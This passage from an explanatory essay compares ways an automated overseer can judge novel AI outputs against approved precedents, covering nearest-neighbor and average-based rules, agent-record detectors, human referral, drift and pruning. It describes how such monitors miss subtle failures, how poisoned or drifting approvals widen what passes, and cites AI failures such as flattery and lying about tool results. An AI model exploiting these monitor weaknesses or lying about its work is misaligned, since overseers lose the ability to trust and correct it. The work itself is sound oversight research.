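| SVHN | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| LSUN | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| iSUN | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Places365 | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average | 37.9% | 29.2% |

Nearest neighbors did better on average, but Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five sources, and two very bad results lowered its average. Sun and colleagues point out that Mahalanobis distance assumes each class follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and a statistical test showed that the real classes did not. Their nearest-neighbor method doesn't make this assumption. It isn't a pure nearest-precedent rule, though, because it measured the distance to the 50th-closest training image.

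Later comparisons have not settled the ranking. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that a multi-scale version of Mahalanobis distance did best in a comparison that included nearest neighbors. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026), which concerns surveillance video, the two methods almost tied. When the training and test footage came from the same dataset, the chance of ranking an abnormal frame above a normal one was 0.707 for nearest neighbors and 0.704 for Mahalanobis distance. When the footage came from different datasets, the figures fell to 0.505 and 0.497, about the same as guessing. Neither method could compensate for embeddings that had mostly recorded what a particular scene looked like.

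Ganguly and colleagues gave both methods only safe text as a reference and tested them on 12 collections of harmful text. Nearest neighbors distinguished harmful text from safe text more reliably than the other method on 11 of the 12. But with either method, catching 95% of the harmful text would have meant flagging at least 80% of the safe text. On several collections of prompts that attack or test chatbots, both methods did worse than guessing because the harmful prompts looked more typical than the safe ones.

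The failures follow a pattern that *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) describes for images. Mahalanobis distance is very good at detecting items that differ greatly from the training data in meaning and style, but it often misses those that differ only slightly. An overseer relying on it could therefore flag a harmless reply because it is in a new language, yet miss a false promise that differs from a true one by a single date.

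### Adjusting for local density

A single distance threshold suits some kinds of output better than others. Suppose approved refund emails are typically 1 unit from their nearest neighbor, and approved poems are typically 5 units from theirs. A new email is 3 units from its nearest precedent, and a new poem is 4 units from its own. With a threshold of 3.5, the overseer accepts the email and flags the poem, even though the email is more unusual for its kind.

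Adjusting for local density means dividing a new output's distance by the usual spacing around its precedent. The email then scores 3 and the poem 0.8, so a threshold of 1.5 flags the email and accepts the poem, reversing the earlier verdicts. Tax's version of the nearest-neighbor rule makes the same adjustment, with a threshold of 1.

Ganguly and colleagues' main method also adapts to density. It draws a ball around each approved text, just large enough to contain a set number of its closest approved neighbors, so the balls are small where approvals are dense and large where they are sparse. The method checks whether a new text falls inside any ball and counts how many balls contain it. It adds two similar measurements based on the other new texts in the batch, then learns which combinations of the four measurements are normal for safe text.

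On six collections of toxic or hateful text, the better of two versions caught 95% of the harmful items while flagging 2% to 19% of the safe ones, compared with 81% to 94% for plain nearest neighbors. Density may not explain all of this improvement, since the method also combines three encoders. These results are also weak evidence about false alarms on new kinds of text, because the safe test texts came from the same sources as the approved ones. On OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal of harmless prompts that look risky, the two versions had false-alarm rates of 22% and 25%, compared with 15% for one of the LlamaGuard models.

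Density adjustment has its own weakness, because it gives an isolated approval a very large ball. In the nine-point example, the odd approval at (9,2) is 5.1 units from its closest neighbor, so its ball reaches output A. The adjustment also doesn't help with output D, which lies outside every ball.

### Agent records and unfamiliar conversations

Records of agents' actions are harder to judge because the overseer has to turn many steps into one list of numbers. The simplest way is to average the steps. If one step in ten is bad, the average moves only a tenth of the way toward it, and the record still looks normal.

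*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested this approach on 1,000 good records and 836 that a language model had corrupted by inserting bad steps. Two standard outlier detectors had precisions of 0.43 and 0.45. Since 46% of the records were corrupted, flagging records at random would have been about as precise. *TrajAD* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models also struggle to tell faulty agent records from normal ones.

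Advani's own detector reads the steps in order and checks whether they suit the task. Its precision was 0.94 and its recall 0.91, which implies that it flagged about 5% of the good records. At the same error rates, precision would fall to about 2% if only one record in 1,000 were faulty. The detector also did worse on records of more than ten steps, partly because it reconstructed long records poorly even when they were valid. Some of its false alarms were therefore on agents that had only done more work. Two further test sets contained only faulty records, so they can't be used to measure false alarms.

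*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of false alarms on novel but harmless outputs. The researchers trained a guard model on about 85,000 labeled conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, such as extreme flattery and lying about whether a software tool had worked. They then added novelty detectors to the guard model. One used Mahalanobis distance from the safe training conversations. Another used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, here one trained on those safe conversations. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

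To test for false alarms, the researchers translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis distance and 20 approved Swahili conversations | 44.8% | 7.6% |

A threshold that flagged 1% of familiar conversations flagged nearly all the Swahili ones, although they were the same kind of harmless conversation. The Mahalanobis detector did catch six percentage points more failures when a set of familiar failures was included, and the average catch rate on the seven unfamiliar kinds alone rose from 31% to 38%. But the monitor still caught fewer than 10% of the lies about tools, so it was much more sensitive to a change of language than to dishonesty.

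The guard model scored perfectly on Swahili, but the test included no harmful Swahili conversations, so a model that never flagged a Swahili conversation would have scored the same.

Twenty approved examples removed most of the false alarms without reducing the share of failures caught. So few examples can hardly have moved the average of a large training set, but they would have increased the measured spread in the direction that separates Swahili from English. Mahalanobis distance shrinks as that spread grows. A prototype rule that used plain distance would probably have kept flagging Swahili. All 500 translated conversations were also new in the same way, which is unusual for new outputs. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues did not test nearest neighbors, so their experiment doesn't show whether a prototype rule or a nearest-neighbor rule works better.

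### Asking a person

An overseer can flag an unfamiliar output for human review instead of refusing it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a system that screens inputs to language models, calculates one average for safe inputs and one for unsafe inputs, and marks any input far from both as unfamiliar. An overseer that has examples of rejected outputs as well as approved ones could use the same three-way split, accepting outputs close to the approved average, blocking those close to the rejected average and sending the rest to a person.

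Taylor and colleagues considered a related problem, in which an AI system learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples and 10,000 counterexamples and then has to make one. If its concept is too simple, it may produce an extremely tiny screwdriver, because that is cheap to make and technically qualifies. If its concept is too narrow, only the exact examples count as screwdrivers, so it can't make any new ones. They call the goal between these extremes a conservative concept, and suggest that it might consist of everything that is unambiguously a screwdriver.

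The ambiguous cases would go to a person, but only when necessary. Taylor and colleagues retell a story about a neural network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones but had learned to detect brightness, because all the Soviet pictures came from sunny days and all the American ones from cloudy days. A better system would have detected that the pictures fitted both explanations and asked which was right. A LessWrong page on *inductive ambiguity* suggests that such a system could also generate new pictures to tell the explanations apart. For an overseer, the answer to one question, such as "Does the language of a reply matter?", could settle hundreds of flags at once.

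Distance from precedents is a crude guide to when to ask a person. A Swahili translation of an approved reply is far from its precedents, but the right verdict is in little doubt. One alternative is "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning. A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the past verdicts, decides a case only if all those hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks a person. Under certain conditions, it makes no serious mistakes and asks only a limited number of questions.

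An overseer could imitate this by running both rules and asking a person whenever the rules disagree. In the nine-point example, a reviewer would see A, B and C and could correct every mistake the rules made on them. But both rules flag D, so the overseer would reject it without asking. KWIK learning has the same limit, because its guarantees require at least one hypothesis to be correct. Taylor and colleagues add that efficient methods existed only for simple sets of hypotheses. An overseer worried about novelty should also refer outputs that both rules flag, which means more reviews.

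In the invented case, if each review takes three minutes, reviewing the 404 flagged outputs takes about 20 hours, or more than two hours for each unacceptable output caught. Refusing them all takes no review time but loses 395 acceptable outputs, including 300 of the 500 new ones. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting before responding to an alarm. An overseer could similarly hold back a single odd output until others like it arrive and then review them together, if nobody needs it urgently.

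How much time this saves depends on the kind of novelty. If the 300 flagged outputs are all in Swahili, a reviewer might read and approve 20 in an hour, and most of the remaining flags would then disappear. If they are 300 unrelated research ideas, approving one does little for the next, and the reviewer needs 15 hours. Referral therefore takes little reviewer time for a customer-service assistant that gains a new market, and much more for a system whose job is to come up with new things.

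Stanford CS259D, a course that discusses Sommer and Paxson's paper on intrusion detection, recommends narrowing a system's scope and giving analysts information that speeds up inspection. An overseer of AI outputs could similarly make each review faster by using a separate approved set for each task and showing the closest precedent beside every flagged output.

A more ambitious way to handle new outputs is to extend the standard itself. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast episode, discusses how an AI system might sensibly extend a concept such as "hot dog" to a combination of sausage and bread that it has never seen. An overseer that could do this reliably would need fewer reviews, but a wrong extension would let an unacceptable output through without review.

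Conservatism also does not ensure safety, because familiar things can be harmful. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes a hypothetical AI system whose task is to produce smiles. If it used only familiar methods, it might give people heroin but would not invent a new drug. The same restriction would prevent a medical research system from proposing a new treatment, unless someone had time to review the proposal.

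## What one unusual approval can let through

If the overseer withdraws the unusual approval at (9,2) in the nine-point example, output C's distance to its closest precedent rises from 1 to 6.08, and the nearest-precedent rule no longer wrongly accepts C. The average moves by only 0.56, to (5,5), and the prototype rule's four verdicts stay the same.

Each of n approvals has a weight of 1/n in the average, and removing one at distance d from the average moves the average by d / (n − 1). A single approval among a thousand therefore hardly matters unless it is very far from the average. Under the nearest-precedent rule, however, an isolated approval decides every case near it, no matter how many other approvals are in the set.

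An isolated approval also adds more to the accepted area than an ordinary one. In the example, the region around each approval is a circle with an area of 7.1. The circles in each group of four overlap so much that together they cover only 14.0, while the odd approval's circle overlaps no others. That approval is one ninth of the approved set but accounts for a fifth of the area that the rule accepts.

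A language model that judges from examples can depend just as heavily on a single example. In Lyu and colleagues' tests of GPT-J, one mislabeled copy of the input usually determined the answer. This is better evidence than Class-RAG's label-flipping test, which changed the whole library rather than one case.

### How far an average can move

Averaging approvals dilutes an odd one, but an extreme one can still badly distort the average. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. Their mean is 6.29. If someone records the fourth as 63.1, the mean rises to 17.65, and a larger error would move it further, without limit.

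The error also raises the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41, which helps to hide it. A common test flags any value more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, but 63.1 is now only 1.79 away. Statisticians call this masking. Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness because it uses the measured spread. In Rousseeuw and Hubert's data on the body and brain weights of 28 animal species, three dinosaurs increase the spread so much in their own direction that they barely stand out. Approving 20 Swahili conversations got most other Swahili conversations accepted, so 20 mistaken approvals of another unusual kind might have the same effect on similar outputs.

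An unusual approval can also weaken the prototype rule by widening its threshold. Suppose the odd approval were at (20,2) and the threshold still had to cover all nine approvals. The threshold would grow from 4.5 to 13.6, and the prototype rule would then accept A, B, C and D. The nearest-precedent rule would newly accept only outputs in a circle around (20,2), and would flag C. Setting the threshold from a percentile of held-back approvals avoids most of this problem.

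These dangers are greatest for raw features such as word counts. If every embedding has length 1, no two are more than 2 units apart, so adding one approval to 100 others can move their average by at most 2/101, or about 0.02.

### The median

The median of the five measurements is 6.28 with or without the error. Rousseeuw and Hubert compare estimates by their breakdown value, the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. Replacing a single value is enough to do this to the mean, while the median requires replacing about half of them. However, the median is less precise when the features are normally distributed. It then needs about 157 approvals to locate the center as precisely as the mean does with 100.

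A median can also be less stable than an average when the approvals form separate groups. Without the unusual approval, the median of each coordinate in the nine-point example is 5. Adding it changes the medians to 7 and 3, which moves the center by 2.83, five times as far as the average moves. With a threshold of 4.5, a rule based on this median would accept C and flag four of the nine approved outputs. The median resists extreme values, but here it falls in the gap between two equal groups, where one extra approval can move it toward either group. Using the median doesn't help with output A either, because A lies at the average and the median of the other eight approvals.

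A more elaborate method, the minimum covariance determinant, finds the most compact subset of a chosen size, such as 75% of the data, and calculates the average and spread from that subset alone. It flags the dinosaurs as outliers. But in a set of approvals that is 95% refund emails and 5% password resets, it could flag all the resets too. It also works best with more than five times as many examples as features, and Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend other methods beyond about 20 features, far fewer than a typical embedding has. They stress that an outlier isn't necessarily an error and that the next step is to find out why it's unusual.

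### Drift when accepted outputs become precedents

If every accepted output joins the approved set automatically, the standard can move a long way without any single approval being very unusual. In the worst case, each new output lies as far out as the rule allows, in the same direction. Suppose both rules have a threshold of t. Under the nearest-precedent rule, each output becomes the precedent for the next, so k approvals move the boundary by kt.

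Under the prototype rule, the new outputs have to pull the whole average along. Starting from n approvals, the next output moves the average by t/(n + 1), the one after that by t/(n + 2), and so on. The total is:

t × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + k)] ≈ t × ln((n + k) / n)

If n and k are both 100, the average moves by 0.69t, while the nearest-precedent boundary moves by 100t. Moving the average by 3t would take about 1,900 outputs.

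Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derive the same logarithmic limit for a detector that updates its average with every item it accepts. They also show that the limit depends on keeping all the old items. Many systems discard old data to keep up with changing conditions. If the detector drops one old item for each new one, every new item can move the average by t/n. A thousand new items could then move an average of 100 items by 10t, compared with 2.4t if the detector kept everything.

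Drift is much more limited when most new items are ordinary. If a fraction ν of them are adversarial and the rest still scatter around the original center, the expected drift never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) times the threshold t, even if the detector discards old items. That limit is about 0.05t when ν is 5% and 0.25t when it is 20%. Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on recorded web traffic. For one type of attack, they calculated that the attacker would need to supply 15.2% of the data, and in simulations the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. The formula assumes that ordinary items haven't changed, which may be false after a company launches a new product.

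They also recommend suspending updates when the false-alarm rate rises above a set level, because an average that has drifted starts to flag ordinary items. This check would not detect drift in the nearest-precedent rule. Adding precedents can only enlarge the region that rule accepts, so its false alarms on familiar outputs never increase. An overseer using it would instead have to check whether it has begun to accept outputs that reviewers previously rejected.

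### Predicate creep

Human review of each step doesn't necessarily prevent drift. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called its predicate. The predicate may have been cleared in the same way. *Left to Their Own Devices* (2010) traces one such chain. A test that identifies where a tumor originated, cleared in 2008, had as its predicate software that helped diagnose autoimmune disorders. The predicate for that software was a 1995 test for illicit drugs. All three used a computer to compare samples with a database.

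Critics call this predicate creep. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) traces the ancestry of the Da Vinci Si surgical robot through 50 devices in 15 product categories, the earliest cleared in 1981. It also describes a metal hip implant that combined three features, each with a different predicate. The manufacturer didn't have to test the combination in patients, and later recalled the implant because it shed particles. An overseer who checks each part of an output against a separate precedent could similarly approve a harmful combination.

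AI products go through the same process. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (2026) examined 27 US devices for intensive care, 24 of which had 510(k) clearance. Most differed only slightly from their predicates, but three had predicates intended for different conditions, body parts and types of image.

The process allows for innovation, and the FDA can require laboratory tests, which Lefkovich and Rothenberg think usually control small changes. But a reviewer who asks only whether the latest step is small may never notice how much the product has changed over the whole chain. Comparing the technical details of every link takes a long time, so they suggest looking for links where the product category changes. An overseer of AI outputs could record a category for each approval and require a full review whenever an output's category differs from its precedent's.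 It could also compare every new output with those that people originally reviewed, rather than with later automatic acceptances.

### Requiring more than one precedent

Another remedy is to require agreement among several precedents. When all the precedents are approved outputs, the overseer can require two within the threshold instead of one. In the nine-point example, this rule correctly flags C, whose second-closest precedent is 6.08 away, and still accepts B, which has approved neighbors at 1 and 1.41. But the overseer would also flag an exact repeat of the output at (9,2). If that approval was legitimate, a customer who asks for the same treatment won't get it. Every new kind of output would also need two approvals before it could serve as a precedent.

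Goodge et al. (2022), in *ARES*, tested how the number of neighbors affects a detector of unusual images. When 1% of the supposedly normal training images were anomalies, its AUC (50 is chance, 100 is perfect) was 82.5 with 10 neighbors and 96.0 with 100. This difference probably overstates the benefit of using more neighbors, because the AUC with 10 neighbors was higher, at 90.7, even when 2% of the images were anomalies. Using 200 neighbors then raised it to 93.3. With clean training data, the number of neighbors made almost no difference.

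A vote among a few neighbors can still be fragile where approvals and rejections are mixed. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, studied how much an item has to change before a nearest-neighbor classifier reverses its verdict. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of the outputs throughout some region. Three random examples from it will all be rejections one time in 1,000. In a large enough collection, any given output will therefore lie very near a spot where the three closest examples are all rejections. For any fixed number of neighbors, the change needed to reverse a verdict shrinks toward zero as examples accumulate, though the classifier's accuracy may remain high.

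Wang and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the number of neighbors grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), where n is the number of examples and d the number of features. For 10,000 examples with ten features, this expression is about 960, which must still be multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. They consider this too many neighbors to be practical.

### Pruning isolated cases

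Their alternative is to consult only one neighbor but prune the examples first. The method keeps an example if a clear majority of the examples around it share its label and no nearby example appears to belong to the other class. It then removes as few of the others as it can while keeping approvals and rejections a set distance apart. The method withstood deliberate changes to the inputs better than ordinary nearest neighbors on two of three datasets, and results on the third, images of handwritten digits, were mixed. However, it needs rejected examples, and its guarantee covers only regions with plenty of data, so it doesn't apply to isolated approvals.

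An overseer who has only approved examples can check how well the others support each one. In *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, Chae, Wang and Qin (2026) tested this on systems that find manufacturing defects by comparing patches of a photograph with stored patches from normal products. They added photographs of defective products until these made up about 5% of the training images, then stored 1% of all the patches.

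Random selection kept defective patches in proportion to their numbers. Selecting for maximum variety, a common way to shrink such a collection, over-represented them by a factor of 16 to 41, because a patch unlike any other adds a lot of variety whether it shows a rare normal pattern or a defect. An overseer who trims a large set of approved examples to a varied sample could therefore increase the share of mistaken approvals.

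Chae and colleagues then scored each image by how well patches from other images could reconstruct it, and kept only the half that scored best. This removed almost all the defective patches from storage and raised the systems' average precision in locating defects by 0.4 to 4.3 points out of 100. But keeping 80% of the images gave better results than keeping half in all 12 comparisons, even though it let in more defective patches in 11 of them. With one dataset and encoder, the score was 47.3 with all the images, 51.6 with half and 53.9 with 80%. When the training images contained no defects, discarding half of them lowered the score by 0.9 points.

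Pruning can also remove isolated cases that are legitimate. *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning* (1998) argues that it is harmful to delete exceptions, meaning examples that disagree with their neighbors. For example, "went" looks like a mistake beside regular past tenses such as "wanted", but a program that deleted it would get a common verb wrong. An approved set can contain similar exceptions, such as a refund outside the usual period for a customer who was in the hospital.

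The overseer can keep an isolated approval but reduce its threshold until a reviewer has confirmed how far the approval should extend. With a threshold of 0.5 around (9,2), an exact repeat would still pass, but C would not.

### Reviewing what enters and what stays

The most direct protection is to check outputs before they become precedents. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents that read the most similar past tasks and their solutions before starting a new task. One answered questions about patient records, one predicted a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. The table shows their success rates depending on which solutions entered their memory.

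| Solutions added | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every new result was worse than storing no new ones, because the agents repeated mistakes from similar past tasks and then stored those results too. The check against correct answers was a substitute for careful human review, and real reviewers would make some errors. The agents were doing tasks rather than judging outputs, but a judge that follows its precedents could pass on errors in the same way.

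The effect of deleting records depended just as much on the quality of the checks. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had repeatedly led to poor results. With the reliable check, deletion raised success rates by 0.9 to 4.3 points. When a language model did the checking, deletion lowered success rates by 3.0 points for driving and 7.6 points for network attacks, and raised them slightly for patient records.

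Expiry takes less work because it requires no judgment about quality. Deleting records that the agents had seldom retrieved shrank the memory by 60% to 85% and changed success rates by at most 1.5 points. But an average success rate barely reflects rare cases, whose records an agent seldom retrieves. Expiry can also make drift worse. Under the prototype rule, dropping old approvals lets the average move faster, and under either rule the originals that people reviewed may expire before the automatic acceptances that followed them. An overseer could avoid this by having someone renew or withdraw old approvals instead of deleting them on a schedule.

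Recording the reason for an approval lets a later reviewer see how a new case differs from the approved one, but a general rule drawn from one case may be wrong. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that decides whether an AI agent may take an action. The system turns users' reports of mistakes into written policies and counts the cases that support or contradict each one. It applies a broad policy only if a cautious estimate of the policy's accuracy is high enough. If the estimate is set so that the true accuracy has a 95% chance of exceeding it, the estimate is 0.22 after one supporting case and 0.76 after ten. Adding one contradicting case to those ten lowers it to 0.66. Kim and colleagues report that the system remained robust when 20% of the users' reports were mislabeled.

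The overseer can set a higher bar for policies that permit actions than for those that forbid them, so that one mistaken approval has little effect beyond its own case. When similar cases have received different verdicts, the system also writes narrower rules and shows them to the judge with the number of cases supporting each, even if that number is small. The judge can then consider exceptions without treating them as general policy.

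Deleting a mistaken precedent may not undo its effects. By one estimate that Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite, about 4.3% of medical devices have a recalled device as a predicate. Under the nearest-precedent rule, outputs accepted because of a mistaken approval may have become precedents themselves, and the overseer will go on accepting outputs that resemble them after the original is deleted. If the overseer records which precedent justified each acceptance, it can find everything that depended on the mistake and send it for review. If it uses an average instead, it can easily subtract the mistaken approval, but it can't tell from the average which later outputs the mistake helped to admit.
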